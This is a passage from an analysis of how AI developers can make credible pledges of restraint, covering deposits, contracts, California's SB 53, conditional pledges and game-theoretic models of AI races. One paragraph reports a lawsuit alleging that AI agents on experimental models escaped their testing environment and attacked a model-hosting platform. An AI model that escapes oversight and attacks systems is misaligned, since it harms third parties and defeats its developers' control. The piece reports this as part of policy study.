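- When to return the deposit. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, the depositor can wait until then and break the promise the next day. The United States could instead keep AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely for as long as it honored its commitment. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach.
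- How large to make it. A deposit that politicians would accept may be too small to matter to a country enriched by AI. The depositor could add to it as the economy grew, or hand over something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.
- How to protect it. A country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach.

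A company is less likely than a state to take back its deposit by force. But its investors might object to leaving billions of dollars idle while competitors spent theirs on computing power. If the deposit were chips that the company could still use, less of its money would sit idle.

Putting a pledge in a contract leaves enforcement to someone with money at stake. For example, a lender could charge a much higher interest rate if the developer broke the pledge. But the two sides can release each other from the contract. The developer could refinance the loan, and a customer with a right to compensation might give it up in return for early access to a better model. The people a catastrophe would harm are not parties to the contract and usually cannot sue to enforce it.

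### Deception law and safety statutes

Public officials can enforce consumer-protection law without a contract with the developer. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The case concerns an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped from the testing environment.

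*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order against the activities at issue in its suit. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

Deception law suits statements about present practice, such as "we monitor every test", better than promises about the future. A developer that made a pledge sincerely and later changed its mind has not obviously deceived anyone. Developers can also reduce their legal risk by saying less or wording their pledges vaguely, which would leave rivals with less information.

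SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, turns some pledges into legal duties. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

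*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California's penalty is small. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a developer that fails to follow its own framework pays at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the probability of detection is 0.4, a single $1 million penalty deters only breaches worth less than $400,000 to the developer. To deter the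 developer in the example above, a court would have to find more than 25,000 violations.

SB 53 also lets developers decide most of what they promise. A framework must describe how the developer sets and uses risk thresholds, but the law sets no minimum for how strict these must be, so a company with a vague framework has little to violate. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

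The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow too. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but only if a model helps to make or release weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Value lock-in and a coup that executives directed themselves could both fall outside this definition.

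Rivals may benefit more from the information the law makes public than from its penalties. They can read each framework and will learn of any material change within a month. They will learn much less about serious incidents. Developers must report these to the state, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will not name companies.

A voluntary pledge can also become law later. Rugaber and colleagues quote the White House accord of September 2026 as stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The accord also calls for a board committee at each company to review auditors' reports.

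### Conditional pledges

A developer takes less risk if it promises restraint only if its rival does the same. Suppose that in the assurance game the developer can see what its rival does before acting. If the rival races, the developer races too and gets 2, instead of the 1 it would get under an unconditional pledge. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, the conditional pledge is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, compared with 2 + *p* for racing. The conditional pledge is therefore better than racing if there is any chance that the rival will restrain. At a probability of 40%, it is worth 2.8, while racing is worth 2.4 and unconditional restraint 2.2.

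The developer loses some of this advantage if it discovers too late that its rival is racing. If it restrains alone for half the period, its payoff might be 1.5. The conditional pledge is then worth 1.5 + 2.5*p* and is better than racing only when *p* is above one third. This is still a lower threshold than the one half that an unconditional pledge requires.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a conditional pledge also changes the rival's choice if the rival believes it. The rival can no longer get 4 by racing alone, because the first developer would race too. It has to choose between 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing, so it restrains itself. The first developer would then be tempted to break its promise and get 4, so the promise still needs a penalty of more than 1 to be believable.

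Two developers can both make conditional pledges and go on racing, each waiting for the other to act first. To avoid this, they could name a date on which both will begin or an outsider who will confirm that both are ready. They also need to state what evidence would satisfy the condition. A developer that promises to slow down once it has "adequate assurance" about its competitors can always find the assurance inadequate. And if the condition covers every competitor, one company that refuses releases all the others from their pledges.

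### When keeping a promise does harm

A penalty large enough to prevent a selfish breach may also prevent a justified one. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model above a certain level of hacking skill and stands to lose $15 billion if it does. Criminals then obtain a similar model from another source, and hospitals and power companies need the developer's model to find and fix their security flaws before the criminals exploit them. The developer would leave them exposed by keeping its promise.

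Patell and Guest see a comparable danger in a "foreclosure guarantee," the strongest device they discuss. A country would build AI systems that refuse to help it dominate others and that help develop new systems only if those would also refuse. Nobody can do this reliably yet, and a method that worked would probably make it harder to correct an AI system's goals. Many researchers consider the ability to make such corrections essential for preventing accidents. Others could also use the method to make malicious principles permanent, causing the lock-in that rivals feared.

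A developer can write exceptions into its pledge for such cases, but each exception also gives it an excuse for breaking the pledge. Suppose that others would detect a breach with probability 0.8, but that half the time the developer could persuade them that an exception applied. It would then pay the penalty with probability 0.4, and the penalty needed to deter a breach worth $10 billion to the developer would rise from $12.5 billion to $25 billion.

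Exceptions weaken a pledge less if they depend on events that outsiders can observe, such as another developer releasing a comparable model, and if an independent body decides whether those events have occurred. Advance notice also helps. SB 53 allows a developer to explain a change up to 30 days after making it, when its rivals may already be behind. If the developer had to give six months' notice instead, it would gain less from abandoning its pledge, and its rivals would have time to respond.

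A pledge can also expire. Patell and Guest note that a country's adversaries might need reassurance only until they had caught up or gained some other advantage. A developer might therefore agree to a heavy penalty for breaking its pledge within two years, then decide whether to renew the pledge. But its rivals would have less reason to restrain themselves as the end date approached, so the developer would have to announce a renewal well before then.

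## Models of a single race: when a pledge slows a rival

In the games described so far, each developer can only show restraint or race. Real developers choose how much care to take, and some start ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race with both features, and several later papers build on it. The model also shows how enmity between developers affects the danger.

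### Racing to the precipice

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, so a team that goes from complete safety to no precautions gains one point. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

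A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the follower stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − *D*. It undercuts the leader only if

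*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because it would lose the prize in a disaster, but with a safety level above *D*/*e* it would lose the race. It therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.3.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | Most the follower could get by undercutting | Risk of disaster |
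|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, because the leader prefers to win however it feels about the follower. So if both teams know who is ahead, a promise reduces the risk if it reassures the follower about the leader, but not if it only reassures the leader about the follower.

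### How a pledge enters the calculation

*Racing to the Precipice* suggests that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, but it does not discuss pledges. The formula implies that a promise not to lock in one's values lowers *e*, while a promise to be careful raises *s* directly.

Suppose that, of the follower's enmity of 0.5, 0.3 comes from lost profits and 0.2 from fear that the leader will impose its values. If the follower fully believes a pledge against lock-in, its enmity falls to 0.3 and the risk falls from 40% to zero. If it thinks the pledge has only an even chance of being kept, its enmity falls to 0.4 and the risk to 25%. Even a doubted pledge reduces the risk here, because developers can adjust their safety gradually.

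The pledge reduces risk much less in a close race. With a lead of 0.05, the same fall in enmity, from 0.5 to 0.3, lowers the risk only from 90% to about 83%. A leader with such a small lead could be completely safe only if its rival hardly cared who won.

The pledge's effect also depends on which rivals believe it. Suppose one follower is 0.3 behind, another is 0.5 behind, and both have an enmity of 1. The closer follower limits the leader's safety to 0.3. If the pledge lowers that follower's enmity to 0.3 but the other follower does not believe it, the leader can raise its safety only to 0.5, leaving a 50% risk.

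A safety pledge can increase the risk of catastrophe if only the leader makes it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.6. If it commits to 0.8 instead, the follower will win with a safety level just under 0.5, and the risk will rise from 40% to 50%. If the leader commits to complete safety, the follower will win with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk will then fall to about 30%, but the leader's payoff will also fall, from 0.6 to 0.35.

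The follower's promise would be more useful. If the follower could bind itself never to let its safety fall below 0.7, the leader could take every precaution and still win. The leader's payoff would rise to 1, and the follower's would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. But this pledge needs a commitment device, because once the leader had chosen complete safety, the follower could get almost 0.7 by breaking its promise and overtaking.

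A pledge against lock-in is still cheap talk in this model, because even an insincere leader can win more safely against a calmer follower.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that costs the winner money. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Firms then have less to lose if a rival wins. If firms donate a share τ of the prize, and *w* measures how much they dislike the chosen causes on the same scale as enmity, their effective enmity is *e* multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

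For example, if firms promise half the prize to causes with a *w* of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.28. That is less than the lead of 0.3, so the leader can be completely safe. The leader is then certain to get a prize worth 0.9 to it, whereas before it had a 60% chance of getting a prize worth 1. A leader that could already be completely safe would gain nothing from the clause.

In this version the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives anything up alone. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. They conclude that the pledge is credible, but their comparison is for a firm that reconsiders during the race, when leaving would bring back the danger. A firm that has already won safely has no such reason to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge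 that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A pledge not to seize power has the same problem, because it also applies only after someone has won.

### More teams and better-informed teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum always lowers the risk, because differences in capability then matter more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to a maximum of 2.

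| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger because they make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because weak teams take the most risks and are less likely to win in a larger field. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

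The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. Races are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Such a team improves its chance of winning only slightly by cutting safety, and it makes a disaster more likely whenever it would have won anyway. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead. But public information is sometimes safer than private information. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 42% if every team's capability is public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

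In this model, pledging openness about capabilities can undo part of the safety gained by lowering enmity. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know only their own capabilities, and each makes promises that lower the other's enmity to 0.5. The average risk falls from 33% to 19%, but only to 23% if they also publish their capabilities. This result doesn't apply to openness about safety work, because the model assumes the teams already predict each other's safety levels correctly.

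### When luck decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. They write *k* for a state's capability minus its safety level, the same quantity as the score above, and give state 1 a probability of winning of

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

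where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If one state's score is 0.3 higher, it wins 57% of the time when *m* is 1, 86% when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the *D*/*e* of the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a developer's odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as researchers become surer of how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build a bomb, and secrecy and spending increased. If AI follows this pattern, developers will find it easiest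 to keep a pledge of restraint while they are still unsure what will work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the warning about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions drastically. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, this switch happens at an *m* of about 6. A pledge to publish capabilities is therefore riskiest when two developers are equally capable and both know how to reach the goal.

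Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its own 40, so accurate information might have prevented much of the buildup. In the case of the Sputnik satellite, accurate information sped up the race. The 1957 launch showed the Americans that they were close behind in a race they had not been treating as urgent, and President Eisenhower made the US satellite program a priority. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as examples, and many other things influenced both governments.

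The safety of the losing side can matter too. If both states run dangerous tests, each suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the overall risk grows. In such a race, a pledge by the leader alone leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

A wide lead can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competition between states, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. That result conflicts with the *D*/*e* formula, in which a wider lead never increases the risk. It also suggests that a developer far ahead of a bitter rival has a strong reason to promise not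 to abuse its victory.

### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Armstrong and colleagues assume a fixed number of teams and don't consider whether a team would do better to stay out of the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of firms affects the risk of an existential catastrophe. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers that risk. In the model, being first is enormously valuable and unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone.

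When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms still race above that level, even though AGI has become so dangerous that a firm expects to lose by achieving it.

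Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe costs every firm 150, and that AGI has a 50% chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is 50 − 75, or −25, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if four others are building it anyway, a firm does better by joining. It expects −75 if it stays out, and 10 − 75, or −65, if it joins with a one-in-five chance of winning. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

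A worse catastrophe need not change this. If the loss were 1,500 instead of 150, staying out would be worth −750 and joining −740, so joining would still be better by 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that players race to AGI "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". In the illustrative calculation, however, this holds only if the firm's entry adds almost nothing to the danger. When the loss is 150, the firm joins as long as its entry raises the probability of catastrophe by less than about six percentage points, but when the loss is 1,500, an increase of about two thirds of a point keeps it out.

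A developer that sincerely fears a catastrophe can therefore still have a selfish reason to race, so its warnings do not prove that it will hold back. A pledge to leave the race might change little, because the others would continue, but a pledge to slow down may do more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

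The *D*/*e* formula offers one explanation for such a response. If the follower gives up 0.1 of its capability, the leader's advantage grows from 0.3 to 0.4. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader raises its safety from 0.6 to 0.8, because caution puts its lead at less risk when the rival is slower. But if the leader gives up 0.1 instead, its advantage shrinks to 0.2 and it lowers its safety to 0.4, so a slowdown by the leader makes the race less safe in this model.

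Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that Armstrong and colleagues' race is static and that the Chicago model extends the same static game. Each firm chooses once, so it cannot watch a rival slow down and then respond. It can take a pledge into account only by knowing about it when it makes its own plans. A developer that announces a slowdown after its rivals have ordered chips and hired staff should expect a weaker effect.

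Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can make it safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work. If that is right, a pledge to spend less on computing power could make AGI less safe when there are only a few developers.

### How far rivals follow

Even if one laboratory credibly slows down, its rivals may slow down only partly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When all three laboratories race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it takes 69 months, and the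 probability falls to about 4%.

If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory. How rivals respond depends on how the prize is divided, and they may not slow down at all.

A pledge can also sound more restrictive than it is. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory that cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to 25% delays its arrival by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22, because its stock of chips doubles every six months. A developer that wants to reassure its rivals about speed would therefore do better to promise a date or a rate of progress than a share of its computing power.

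Gan separates two reasons for racing: each laboratory wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan removes the two reasons in either order and averages the results. The contest for the prize then accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and for 44% if it is 25%. This suggests that pledges to share the gains from winning could slow a race even if they did not mention speed. In the extreme case where every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule, but real laboratories publish late and leave things out.

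Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The size of the effects depends on these choices. Rivals slow down in both Gan's model and the Chicago one, but in Gan's they respond only partially, so a developer cannot expect them to match its restraint.

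### When rivals distrust a warning

All these models assume that developers agree on how dangerous the technology is. In practice, one may discover a danger before the others and have to persuade them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, considers two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a warning could slow a competitor, the laboratory that receives one may suspect the sender of exaggerating.

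Distrust can greatly weaken a warning. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. An honest rival would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After an honest warning, the laboratory should raise its estimate to about 69%. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival would issue a warning whatever it had found, the same warning should raise its estimate only to about 30%. A laboratory that would pause once its estimate reached 50% would therefore pause only in the first case.

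The paper's main result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its present state well past the point where one would expect it to change. In the paper, laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action. This is a problem for pledges to stop when risk passes a threshold, because a developer that fears its rivals has a reason to choose a threshold it will hardly ever reach.

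Laboratories can also damage their credibility by disclosing only the evidence that makes a danger look severe. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. A developer that invokes its pledge to stop would be more persuasive if it published its less alarming results too, along with a test that others could run on their own models. But a developer that is far ahead may find a danger that appears only in its own system, which rivals would be least able to check.

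*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that everyone can verify a safety warning, and finds that the warning can still make a competitor speed up. Dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests that its sender has made progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair their systems. Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

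In Ding's model, a laboratory that has found a danger decides whether to report it, and a rival then decides whether to accelerate. A report makes acceleration less attractive to the rival by confirming the danger, but more attractive by revealing the laboratory's progress. Advanced laboratories lose most when a rival speeds up, so they report less often. The rival knows this, so it does not treat every warning as a sign of a breakthrough.

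For example, suppose that 60% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that the rival accelerates only if it thinks the sender has at least a 50% chance of being advanced. Acceleration lowers the sender's payoff by 4 if it is advanced and by 2 if it is not. Reporting raises the sender's payoff by 4, minus a private loss that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. In equilibrium, 10% of the advanced laboratories and 15% of the others report their findings, and the rival accelerates after half of the reports.

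Rewarding such reports can intensify the race. If the benefit rises from 4 to 6, the reporting rates rise to 15% and 22.5%, but the rival now accelerates after three quarters of the warnings. The reporting laboratories' average progress stays the same, so an observer looking only at the reports would miss the change.

Warnings still reduce the risk of an accident on balance if the sender gives them only to prevent it. The sender suffers from both the accident and the rival's acceleration, so it warns only when the defensive benefit outweighs the harm from that acceleration. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if the sender has other rewards for warning, such as a subsidy. The result that warnings provoke rivals also holds only while the race is open. If the sender's lead were insurmountable, news of its progress would discourage the rival.

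Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The evidence is clearer that developers react to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it started working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

A developer that stops because its model has crossed a danger threshold sends the same mixed message. Its rivals learn that the danger is real, but also that the capability is within reach and the developer ahead of them has paused. Ding finds that a confidential channel for reporting to defenders, used alongside public warnings, can sharply reduce the chance that each public warning provokes a rival. A developer could therefore promise to give defenders details of a dangerous capability before it explains publicly why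 it has stopped.

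## A model of firms that adjust their speed over time

Firms in the single-race models cannot respond when a rival slows down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. They ask when the firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without government intervention.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

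At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so if time is measured in years, a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has.

The safety threshold is the highest capability that is safe given the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, so a firm at full speed eventually overtakes it. Only the more advanced firm's capability matters for safety. If it exceeds the threshold, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits; otherwise there is no danger. The risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

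In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, *h*. A hazard of 0.10 a year means about a 9.5% chance of disaster within a year.

A firm's profit rises by *a* for each unit of its own capability and falls by *b* for each unit of its rival's, with *a* greater than *b*. Development itself costs nothing. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r* and ignore harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some of that harm into account.

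The racing strategy is to go at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions:

- Two tied firms race up to the threshold, then both move at speed *g* to stay on it. If they are already above it, they pause until it catches up, unless the wait would be so long that racing pays better.
- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead makes its most profitable choice, knowing that the other will race to catch up. It may let the other firm draw level, or it may race on.

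Under this strategy, a leader that slows down gives up its lead, and a follower that races is not breaking any understanding.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose that two firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at *g*(*a* − *b*) a year and there is no risk. The value of all future profits, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

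1 / [*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)].

If both race, profit grows faster, at *a* − *b*, but a disaster could end it at any time. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so racing is worth

1 / [*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*)].

Pacing is worth at least as much when *r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*) ≥ *r* − *g*(*a* − *b*), which simplifies to

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the growth that each firm gives up when both pace. For example, let *g* be 0.5, *a* 0.3, *b* 0.2 and *r* 0.15. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current annual profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*). The cutoff hazard is 0.05. Racing is worth 14.3 times current annual profit at a hazard of 0.02 and 6.7 times at 0.10.

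### Three regions

Even if both firms would be better off pacing, each may keep racing while the other does. For a leader on the threshold, each year of pacing costs (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth, or 0.15 in the example. When both firms pace, each recovers (1 − *g*)*b*, or 0.10, because its rival's slower progress does it less damage. A leader whose rival will race regardless recovers nothing, so it slows down only if the hazard is above 0.15.

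Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. They look for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and that neither firm would gain by abandoning, whatever those positions are.

| Hazard in the example | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Strategies in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (below 0.05) | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
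| 0.10 (from 0.05 to 0.15) | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 (above 0.15) | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

The middle region has a width of (1 − *g*)*b*, so it is wider when a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits more.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.10 would fall in the high-risk region. With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs. But if the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, patient firms are more inclined to pace, because they give more weight to the larger risks that come later.

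### What the regions imply for pledges

The model contains no pledges, so its lessons for them are inferences.

In the low-risk region, a pledge to pace cannot hold without a penalty, because either firm could earn at least the racing value by breaking it, whatever the other did. At a hazard of 0.02, the penalty would have to exceed 4.3 times the firm's current annual profit, even if its rival responded at once. The firms have little reason to accept such a penalty, because both prefer racing. The public might still object to a 2% annual risk of disaster, but the firms' profits do not reflect that objection.

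In the middle region, a pledge could determine which outcome occurs. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain permanent pacing if each paces for as long as the other does and both race forever once either stops. If the firms publicly promised to act this way, each would know what the other expected. The promise would need no outside penalty, because a firm that broke it would see its value fall from 10 to 6.7.

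Slowing down without such an understanding can fail. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, but the rival races throughout, and the firm then has to resume racing. The firm ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make it reject the slowdown if it expects that its rival won't slow down in response.

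The size of a leader's lead also limits what it can credibly promise. At a hazard of 0.10, a leader on the threshold prefers to wait for its rival only if its lead is less than about 2.7 units, or 2.7 years of full-speed work. Its profit shrinks by about 5% a year while it waits, so a longer wait would lose it more profit than the safety was worth. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold waits however large its lead.

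Delay can also make a pledge useless. When the firms are tied above the threshold, again with a hazard of 0.10, they prefer to pause only if the threshold will catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because a pause would leave them exposed to the danger for years while their profits did not grow.

A pledge to cooperate also needs to specify the safety limit. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. This is true in the example at a hazard of 0.10, where each firm could expect more than 20 times its current profit from taking turns, compared with 10 times from pacing. But the arrangement repeatedly takes the more advanced firm above the threshold, so what is best for cooperating firms may be more dangerous than what they promised the public.

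In the high-risk region, a pledge seems hardly necessary, because pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. This is less reassuring when two firms are tied, because if one is certain that the other will race whatever happens, it cannot lower the risk by slowing down. The other will cross the threshold anyway. Always racing fails as an equilibrium because a firm with a lead would want to slow down, so its rival should not expect it to race forever. That reasoning assumes each firm can see what the other is doing.

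### Hidden capabilities

Developers often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the rival cannot see the new capability, which earns no profit and causes no danger.

A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices, the firm has built a lead that the rival cannot close, even at full speed. With *g* at 0.5 and a three-year lag, the lead is 1.5 units. In the example, this lead keeps the firm's profit about 35% higher than if the rival had kept up.

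The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example. Pacing is still worth 10, so a pledge to pace fails wherever secret racing is worth more than 10.

| Lag before the rival notices | Value of secret racing, hazard 0.06 | Value of secret racing, hazard 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| 1 year | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 3 years | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 6 years | 14.4 | 10.1 |

Firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 1.0 year at a hazard of 0.06 and about 5.8 years at 0.10. At hazards above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it with any lag. However, when capabilities are hidden, joint racing is also stable at every level of risk, because neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. A pledge could therefore still matter above the cutoff.

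Visibility also affects whether a rival should believe a pledge. With no lag, a firm that intends to race gets a payoff of 6.7 whether or not its rival believes its promise to pace, because the rival responds at once. With a one-year lag, being believed raises this payoff to 7.3, so the firm has a motive to lie. A pledge to pace is more believable if it comes with a way to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company.

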